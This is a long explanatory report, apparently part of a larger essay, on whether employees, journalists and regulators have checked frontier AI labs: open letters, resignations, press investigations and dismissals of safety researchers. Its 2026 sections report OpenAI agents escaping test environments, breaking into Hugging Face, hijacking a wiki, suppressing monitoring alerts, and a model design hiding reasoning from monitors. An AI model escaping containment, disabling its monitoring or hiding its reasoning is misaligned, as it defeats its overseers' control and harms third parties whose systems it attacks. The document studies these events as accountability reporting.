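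The employees' threat to quit was believable because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them all. If they had left, the board would have had little left to govern. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI had been preparing a sale to let employees sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Employees probably had other motives too. Many admired Altman, the directors had barely explained their decision, and some staff later told Business Insider that colleagues had pressured them to sign.

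The episode matters because insiders' complaints had reached people with the power to act. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The directors acted on these concerns. The staff, most of whom had never seen the memo, then forced them to back down, and Sutskever himself signed the letter.

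Staff power therefore does not automatically check a lab's leadership. Equity gives employees a stake in the company's growth, so they may side with a chief executive against a board that puts growth at risk. Former OpenAI employees stayed quiet about the company to protect their equity, which also gave current employees a reason to defend it. It is also easier to get 90% of a workforce to sign a demand that protects their savings than one that would delay a profitable model.

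### Former employees in court

Former employees can still testify about what a company promised them, even though they can no longer threaten to quit. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to consider their brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control, which the former employees argued would violate its mission. They said managers had cited nonprofit control to recruit staff and assure them that the company would act responsibly. Four of the twelve had signed the right-to-warn letter.

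In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It credited discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had legal power over the nonprofit and could have blocked the restructuring. The former employees had no such power, so their brief was probably a minor cause. It may still have helped by giving officials firsthand accounts that the company could not easily dismiss as a rival's complaints.

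### Letters on military AI and on the pace of development

In early 2026, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged their companies to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said kept similar limits. The signatories were defending a rival's position, and they had less leverage than the Maven protesters because their employers could gain a large customer by ignoring them.

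The largest of these letters about AI safety, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was published on July 28, 2026. In it, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work. Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatories by August 2.

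The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Many of them "don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. The mild wording probably won more signatures, but it also meant that the statement made no specific demand for the companies to refuse.

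Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so it was hardly a protest against management. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). About a quarter of the early signatories still withheld their names, compared with nearly half in 2024.

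*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. These shares are far below the 90% who backed Altman, and nobody threatened to stop work.

| Action | Main demand | Signatories | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End a military contract | More than 4,000 | Resignations and damage to recruiting | Level 3: Google let the contract expire and adopted principles, part of which it later dropped |
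| Altman's return, 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | More than 700 of about 770 | A credible mass move to Microsoft | Level 3: met within days, but it weakened oversight |
| Court brief, 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control | 12 former employees | Firsthand evidence | Level 3: OpenAI changed its plan, mainly under pressure from state officials |
| Military limits, 2026 | Resist Pentagon pressure | Nearly 1,000 | Reputation | Level 1: wide publicity; OpenAI still made a deal |
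| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Government help to build tools for pacing AI | More than 1,100 at launch | Expertise and senior names | Level 2: OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

Many signatures were not enough to win. The Maven protesters and Altman's supporters each demanded something their employer could grant on its own, and they could harm it if it refused. *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the government, which does not employ the signatories and loses nothing if they resign.

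### Resignations with public reasons

A person who resigns and explains why gives up pay and influence, which is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, so the warning is more credible as a sign of sincere worry. The worry may still be mistaken, and people who leave may have other reasons as well.

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 carried particular weight because he helped lead its team on controlling very advanced AI. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. After Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI dissolved the team, and less than two weeks after Leike's criticism it created the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. OpenAI was also facing criticism over its exit agreements at the time, so it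 is hard to say which criticism had more effect.

Later resignations show that a company may not have to change much when staff leave and voice concerns. In January 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, announced that he had left and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 and warned in a New York Times essay that advertising in ChatGPT could lead the company to exploit what users confide in the chatbot. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March over the Pentagon agreement. OpenAI went ahead with the advertising and kept the agreement, though it revised some of the terms after public criticism.

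Jacob Coxon's resignation reached the widest audience. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that he was leaving the industry. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He said that the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also said that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. He offered an insider's judgment and did not disclose a hidden document or test.

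Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as intended) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Hubinger kept his job. His statement was arguably more informative than Coxon's, because he is responsible for much of the work he called unfinished.

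Whether a worried researcher does more good by leaving than by staying depends on who else leaves and who replaces them. One resignation barely affects the output of a company with thousands of staff, but it can shift the balance of opinion in a small team much more. Suppose that five people in a safety team of 20 would object to a rushed release, and four of them quit. The team loses a fifth of its labor but four-fifths of its likely objectors. If the company hires less worried people to replace them, the team returns to full size with fewer people likely to object.

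A departure can still push companies to compete on safety if the researcher joins a more careful rival, as Leike did when he left OpenAI and moved to Anthropic the same month. No rival gained from Coxon's exit, since he criticized both labs and left the field. Staying and speaking openly is probably better for someone with real influence over a release, provided the company tolerates it. An employee whose objections managers already ignore gives up little internal influence by leaving and may win a public audience.

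### What led to the September 2026 calls for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. The heads of the other leading labs agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order: Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, replied within about an hour, Altman later at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. It is tempting to credit the employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier, but several other things had happened by then:

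- On June 4 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause AI development.
- By mid-July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was saying that everyone at the frontier agreed on outside testing, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.
- On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- On July 28 the employees published their letter.
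- On September 8 Coxon resigned.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is the growing use of AI to build better AI, which he says has sped up progress since roughly the summer. The other is the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He does not give employee pressure or Coxon as a reason. A chief executive has some motive to leave out pressure from staff, but Amodei had signed the July letter himself, and his company had asked for a pause mechanism before the letter existed.

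It is also unclear whether the letter influenced the other chief executives' replies. Musk was the first to agree, though he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown and few if any of his employees had signed. He also had a commercial tie to Anthropic, a major customer for his data centers. Altman was already discussing the need to pace AI with White House officials by the time of the letter, and he described the break-in as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

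Politics is another possible explanation. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and legislators had begun to think that cracking down on AI would win votes. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Coxon's resignation drove the public debate that week, although Amodei's essay was not necessarily a direct response. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the same fears as Coxon when he promised a bill to pause AI development, but he had been pushing for a ban before Coxon quit.

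Some critics saw self-interest in Amodei's call for a slowdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A leading company does stand to gain from a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind, but that motive explains Anthropic's position better than it explains why competitors agreed.

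The July letter most likely made the September calls easier without causing them. Amodei used its vocabulary and linked to its website. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had signed it to help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. Each chief executive could see that senior people at rival labs shared the worry, which made it less risky to be the first to voice it. But the letter asked only for tools to slow AI later, while Amodei wanted an immediate slowdown. The break-in and the speed of progress better explain why he went further than the letter.

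The calls were a level 2 outcome. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and in October the company announced that six METR staff members had received it. That is a level 3 change, though the July signatories had not asked for it. The known changes to model development, at level 4, had other causes. Altman said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause some training, and in August the company slowed work on its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed a law that would make frontier labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Congress has not enacted it.

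## What press investigations revealed and what followed

Coxon and the signatories of the open letters gave the public their judgment of the labs but little new evidence. Investigative reporters can supply evidence by obtaining documents and comparing several insiders' accounts. Their findings have sometimes led a company to change its rules within days, but stories about rushed safety testing have had much less effect.

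### Computing power and the GPT-4o tests

In May 2024, days after Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned, Fortune reported that their team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said anonymously that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Their accounts supported the complaint Leike had made under his own name.

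When senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would keep the promise, Altman said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". That version is easier to keep, because OpenAI could count work it would do anyway to make its products reliable, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI is not known to have published figures that would let outsiders check either version. The reporting reached level 2, a company response.

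In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. Managers had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. One of the Post's anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the testing team, also unnamed, said the tests were adequate but conceded that the schedule had been tight and that the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

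The Post's evidence showed that the tests were hurried, but not that GPT-4o was dangerous. In August OpenAI published its safety report on the model, which rated its persuasiveness as just inside the "medium" band. OpenAI's policy allowed it to release models rated medium or lower. Hurried testing is still a problem even if the model turns out to be acceptable, because on the same schedule testers could miss a serious fault in the next one. This story also reached level 2.

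### The Financial Times on shorter testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months, according to eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3, OpenAI's upcoming reasoning model.

OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because a computer can run in an afternoon a set of questions that once took people weeks. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work.

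The article had no visible effect on the release. OpenAI launched o3 five days later, and METR noted that it had tested the model in a relatively short time. The day before the launch, OpenAI had published a revised safety policy that relied more on automated tests to keep up with faster releases. The policy also let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI had presumably drafted the policy before the article appeared, so the article neither caused nor prevented the revision. The outcome was level 2.

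### Meta's chatbot rules

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published Jeff Horwitz's report on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Reuters's questions therefore led Meta to change the rules before the story was published. Reporters normally put their findings to a company in advance, so measuring an investigation's effect only from the publication date misses changes of this kind.

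Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day. On August 25, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 44 other attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies about the risks to children, citing reports about chatbots (Werner, 2025, *California AG to AI Industry*). In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots.

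At the end of August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and not to hold romantic conversations with them. This puts the case at level 4 because Meta changed the models' training as well as the written rules. Reuters clearly prompted Meta to delete the passages, since the company removed them when asked about them. The new training is harder to attribute to Reuters. It came two weeks after the investigation, but parents' lawsuits were also putting pressure on the whole industry, and OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers days later.

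An earlier investigation suggests how much the document mattered. In April 2025 Horwitz had reported in the Wall Street Journal that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta dismissed the newspaper's tests as artificial, although it tightened some restrictions. It could not easily dismiss the rules in the document, because its own lawyers had approved them. Like OpenAI's exit agreements, the rules were easy for readers to judge and for the company to fix.

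### Who disclosed OpenAI's incidents in 2026

OpenAI disclosed its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). Hugging Face had its own reasons to investigate and publish, so the public would have learned of the breach even without leaks from OpenAI employees or questions from reporters.

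California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, the law requires reports only of critical incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Much of what followed therefore became public through voluntary statements and outside discoveries.

| What became public | When, in 2026 | Who disclosed it first |
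|---|---|---|
| Another unreleased model had escaped its test environment | July 20 | OpenAI |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, followed by OpenAI on July 21 |
| OpenAI had missed warning signs before the break-in | Late August | OpenAI, in a technical report |
| Agents had hijacked a German-language wiki | Early September | Independent researchers |
| Agents had been probing Hugging Face since May | By September 17 | Apparently reporters |
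| Incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and US government websites | Late September | Unclear: newspapers covered them, but OpenAI or officials may have spoken first |
| Agents had targeted the Australian government a second time | About October 1 | OpenAI |
| Agents used inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts | Early October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | November 16 | California, citing what OpenAI had told its investigators |

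OpenAI disclosed several serious failures itself, including some that outsiders would have struggled to find. But it was slow to disclose at least one incident that had harmed someone else. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the company had reportedly known about the German wiki for months before independent researchers revealed it. Koch and his co-authors say the company took weeks to disclose at least one incident. Either way, the site's owners had less chance to protect themselves.

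The September disclosures probably changed how OpenAI reports such incidents. Altman admitted, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked," and the company conceded it needed clearer standards. Around October 1 it said it had alerted more than 100 organizations to misaligned agent activity, in which its agents had acted against its instructions or intentions. It also created a framework for identifying and disclosing such activity. This is a level 3 change that addresses the specific failure the researchers had exposed. But state attorneys general had been demanding more transparency since August, so they share the credit with the researchers and reporters.

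### What two employees had warned about

Reporters' most important finding was that OpenAI's managers had been warned about security before July. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report of September 29, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the break-in. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

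Some of these claims are better supported than others. The Times saw the messages, so there is little reason to doubt that employees warned executives or that executives replied as reported. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who might not have known about every measure the company took. It is also unclear from the newspaper's account how closely the warnings matched what later went wrong. A general email about weak monitoring would have given executives less to act on than one that identified a specific hole in a test environment.

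The employees' warnings may look better in hindsight, since somebody in a company with thousands of staff has probably warned about most things that could go wrong, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar emails executives received about dangers that never materialised. But there was other evidence besides these warnings. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents were hijacking Hugging Face accounts and looking for weaknesses in the site as early as May. By OpenAI's own account, summarised in Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

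OpenAI later gave some indirect support to the employees' complaint. In late October it said it had replayed the July incident through its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. A replay is an easier test than a live incident because engineers already know what they are looking for. Still, the result suggests better monitoring could have given staff more than a day to intervene.

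*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Times report, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took all safety concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and acted immediately when outside researchers reported security flaws. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve faster. But independent researchers, who had found flaws that let them see employees' internal messages, told the Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports.

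OpenAI's technical report in August had described signs that its systems missed, but the public learned of the warnings from employees only when the Times published them. Revealing those warnings was probably the reporting's clearest contribution, since neither Hugging Face nor the researchers who found the wiki incident could have known what executives had read in their email that spring. On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas complained that OpenAI's August 31 letter to Congress had also left out the warnings.

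The warnings reached executives who had the power to act, but they prioritized the release date. The public learned about the exchange only after the break-in, too late for the Times report to prevent it, though the report could still help assign blame. The report's direct outcome was level 2.

### Subpoenas, a lawsuit and a federal inquiry

Official action began long before the Times published the employees' warnings. In August a coalition of states demanded answers from OpenAI about the break-in (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On August 24 the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) said it had subpoenaed the company.

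In its subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General's Office defined the July intrusion by referring to OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's technical report, and it cited no newspaper. The investigators evidently worked from what the two companies had published, which may also have prompted the subpoena.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California also began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta had already secured binding security commitments from the company in 2025 in return for approving its restructuring, according to a Politico report relayed in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026). Bonta said that his office had been engaged with the incident "since the start", and he issued an investigative subpoena around October 1.

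On November 16 California sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate protection. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state argues that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers deceptive and unlawful business practices. The state also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the safety or rights of the community.

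California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, the company told state officials that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with the state and published both its own technical report and an independent one, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents, but according to 杨, OpenAI has had the most, and experts consider some of its incidents the most troubling.

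*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. The state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. An order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

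It is less clear what prompted the federal inquiry. The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) says the agency opened the inquiry in the summer, so the Times report of September 29 cannot have caused it. The New York Post had made the existing investigation public, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) reports that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies by mid-October.

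None of this had reached level 5 by early December. A subpoena creates a legal duty only to hand over information, and a lawsuit creates no duty until a court rules or the parties settle. The White House also obtained commitments from AI companies in September, including one to work with outside evaluators, but President Trump called them only "morally binding".

Officials responded mostly to the incidents and to what Hugging Face and OpenAI published about them, and press reporting played a smaller part. Casar's letter relied on the Times for its questions about the employees' warnings, and stories about the wiki and other incidents gave officials reason to suspect that OpenAI had not told them everything. Some of the strongest points in California's complaint came from OpenAI. Boone notes that the complaint cites the company's report about agents disabling their monitoring and its research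 on how more capable models become harder to supervise.

### Why OpenAI paused training

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, which is a level 4 outcome. The Times report appeared during the pause, which may suggest a link but does not establish one.

The report is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's pause, which began nine days earlier. OpenAI said it paused because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. A reporter's questions can change a company's behavior before publication, as they did at Meta, but OpenAI had an obvious reason of its own to stop. Repeated criticism since July may have made managers quicker to act on a new escape, which would make publicity a minor cause at most.

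A similar caution applies to OpenAI's decision not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), another summary of the Times report, mentions the decision, so OpenAI had evidently decided before the report appeared.

The House Democrats asked OpenAI in their October 29 letter to keep its pause in place until independent oversight existed. OpenAI later said the pause had ended four weeks before the letter. The lawmakers may have had other restrictions in mind, but the mismatch shows how little even members of Congress could tell about what a lab was doing.

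### Anonymous sources, mistakes and leak hunts

Most of these stories relied on anonymous sources. Anonymity protects employees from dismissal, but it also hides their motives and how much they saw themselves. A reporter can reduce the problem by finding several independent sources, as the Financial Times did, or by seeing documents, as the Times did. Readers still have to trust the reporter's choice of what to include, because neither newspaper could publish everything it had without risking exposing its sources.

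A disputed Reuters report from November 2023 shows how press reports about AI labs can go wrong. It said that OpenAI researchers had sent the board a letter about a powerful AI discovery shortly before the board dismissed Altman, and that the letter was one factor in the dismissal. Reuters had not seen the letter. The Verge soon quoted a source who said the board had never received it, and later testimony about the dismissal centred on Altman's conduct. The research project in the story, Q*, did exist, so the sources may have been right about the project and wrong about its role in the dismissal. But by then millions of people had read that a secret breakthrough had led to the crisis.

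Companies try to identify employees who leak information. In February 2025, Meta said it had fired roughly 20 employees for leaking. OpenAI reportedly checked the personal phones of three safety researchers before dismissing them in the autumn of 2026. Searches like these may deter employees from sending trade secrets to the press, but they give employees with evidence of a danger the same reason to be afraid.

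Official inquiries can expose insiders too. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the state's subpoena demands the names of employees who had raised safety concerns. Investigators need witnesses, and some of those employees might welcome the chance to testify. But to comply, OpenAI would have to list its internal critics, including some who may have spoken up on the understanding that their names would stay confidential.

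### Access and licensing deals

Reporters who cover AI compete for interviews, early looks at new models and tips about upcoming announcements. Companies can give this access to friendly reporters and withhold it from critics. After Karen Hao published a critical profile of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review in 2020, the company refused to talk to her for three years, by her account. She kept reporting on OpenAI and later wrote a book about it. A daily beat reporter, who has to match rivals' stories about every release, might find losing access harder.

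Many publishers now earn money from the AI developers they cover by licensing articles to them for training models or answering users' questions. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, signed such a deal with OpenAI in May 2024. The Journal reported that it could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of News Corp's annual revenue of about $10 billion. The share of profit is larger, because licensing existing articles costs a publisher very little.

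Several of the most damaging investigations came from outlets with deals of this kind:

- The Financial Times licensed its journalism to OpenAI in April 2024 and published its story on shortened testing a year later.
- Reuters agreed to supply news to Meta's chatbot in October 2024 and exposed the chatbot rules ten months after that.
- The New York Post revealed the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI in 2026, while the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals of the safety researchers.
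- Vox's parent company announced a deal with OpenAI a week after the second report on the exit agreements, and Vox went on publishing critical articles about OpenAI with a note disclosing the deal.

These examples show that a licensing deal does not silence an outlet, but they are weaker evidence against subtler effects. If an editor declined to pursue a story because of a deal, outsiders would probably never hear about it. A better test would compare how an outlet's coverage changed after it signed with how coverage changed at similar outlets that did not sign. No such comparison is publicly known for AI companies.

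A newspaper's financial interests can also bias its coverage against a lab. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the case was still open when the paper published the employees' warnings. Readers therefore have reason to check its evidence carefully, but the emails it saw would be just as damaging if a newspaper with no stake in the dispute had reported them.

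## Dismissals that staff call retaliation

Journalists need insiders, and dismissals can make insiders less willing to talk. Since 2024 OpenAI has dismissed at least five people who had raised concerns about safety or security. In every case the company gave another reason for the dismissal, which the dismissed person disputed.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on Sutskever and Leike's team at OpenAI, which worked on how to control very advanced AI. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and Fortune (2024) wrote the next month that the company had reportedly fired him for leaking.

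In June he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had written an internal memo in 2023 warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against foreign spies. After a security incident, he shared the memo with board members, and OpenAI formally warned him for doing so. By his account, OpenAI later told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

The alleged leak involved a different document, which set out ideas for safety and security measures on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aschenbrenner had sent it to three outside researchers for comment and called it benign, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). He said that he had removed sensitive details first, and that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. If he described the line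 accurately, it revealed little, because OpenAI had announced in July 2023 that it wanted to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence within four years.

Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign the 2023 staff letter demanding the board's resignation. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi lists this point but warns that it is only one side of the story. In July 2024 an OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company appreciated his security concerns and that they had not led to his departure.

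Both sides agree that he sent a document outside the company, but they disagree about why OpenAI fired him for it. OpenAI's written warning, if it exists, would be good evidence of whether the company had punished him for taking a concern to its own board.

### The executive who opposed an adult mode

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica, partly because she doubted the company could keep it away from teenagers.

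OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male coworker and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false", according to *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, a short summary by the North Dakota radio station KFGO.

This case is even harder for outsiders to judge than Aschenbrenner's, because the alleged misconduct has nothing to do with the policy she opposed. The accusation could be true even if some managers were glad to lose a critic. It could also be false, or describe something the company would normally have handled with a warning. It would help to know when the coworker complained, because a complaint made before she objected to the adult mode would be hard to explain as a pretext. Companies usually keep such complaints confidential, with good reason,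 since publishing them could expose the person who complained.

### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. They had fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders look at them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026).

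Much of the dispute concerns chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. In a 2025 position paper, lead authors Korbak and Balesni and contributors from several companies called the chance to check models this way "fragile". Developers can lose it by building models that do more of their reasoning where people can't read it.

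OpenAI has not published its reasons for each firing. Korbak and Wang posted about what they had been told, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covered their posts. Koch and his co-authors quote Balesni.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied monitorability, including why it had dropped in the Astra models; technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR, given orally and not in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" |
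| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough | She had accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal and reported her mistake within minutes |
| Balesni | Tested models for misalignment; worked on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable; helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | Senior colleagues supported the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing materials |

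Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

### The Signal chats

The investigation reportedly started after The Information reported on September 1 that OpenAI's new Astra model owed some of its performance to a design that hid more of its reasoning. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. That month, security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

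Some of the three had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety research organization Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected them of passing him details of its model designs. Constantin reports that the chats were set to delete messages after a chosen time.

This setting is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Someone hiding a leak would use it, but many people also use it to keep their conversations private. It also deleted messages that might have cleared the researchers. Contact with Redwood was not improper in itself, since OpenAI had let Redwood and METR in for six days after the Hugging Face break-in, as Nolan notes. The public does not know whether Greenblatt took part in that visit or when the chats happened.

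### The charge and the denial

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told TechCrunch it had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their contributions to safety and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

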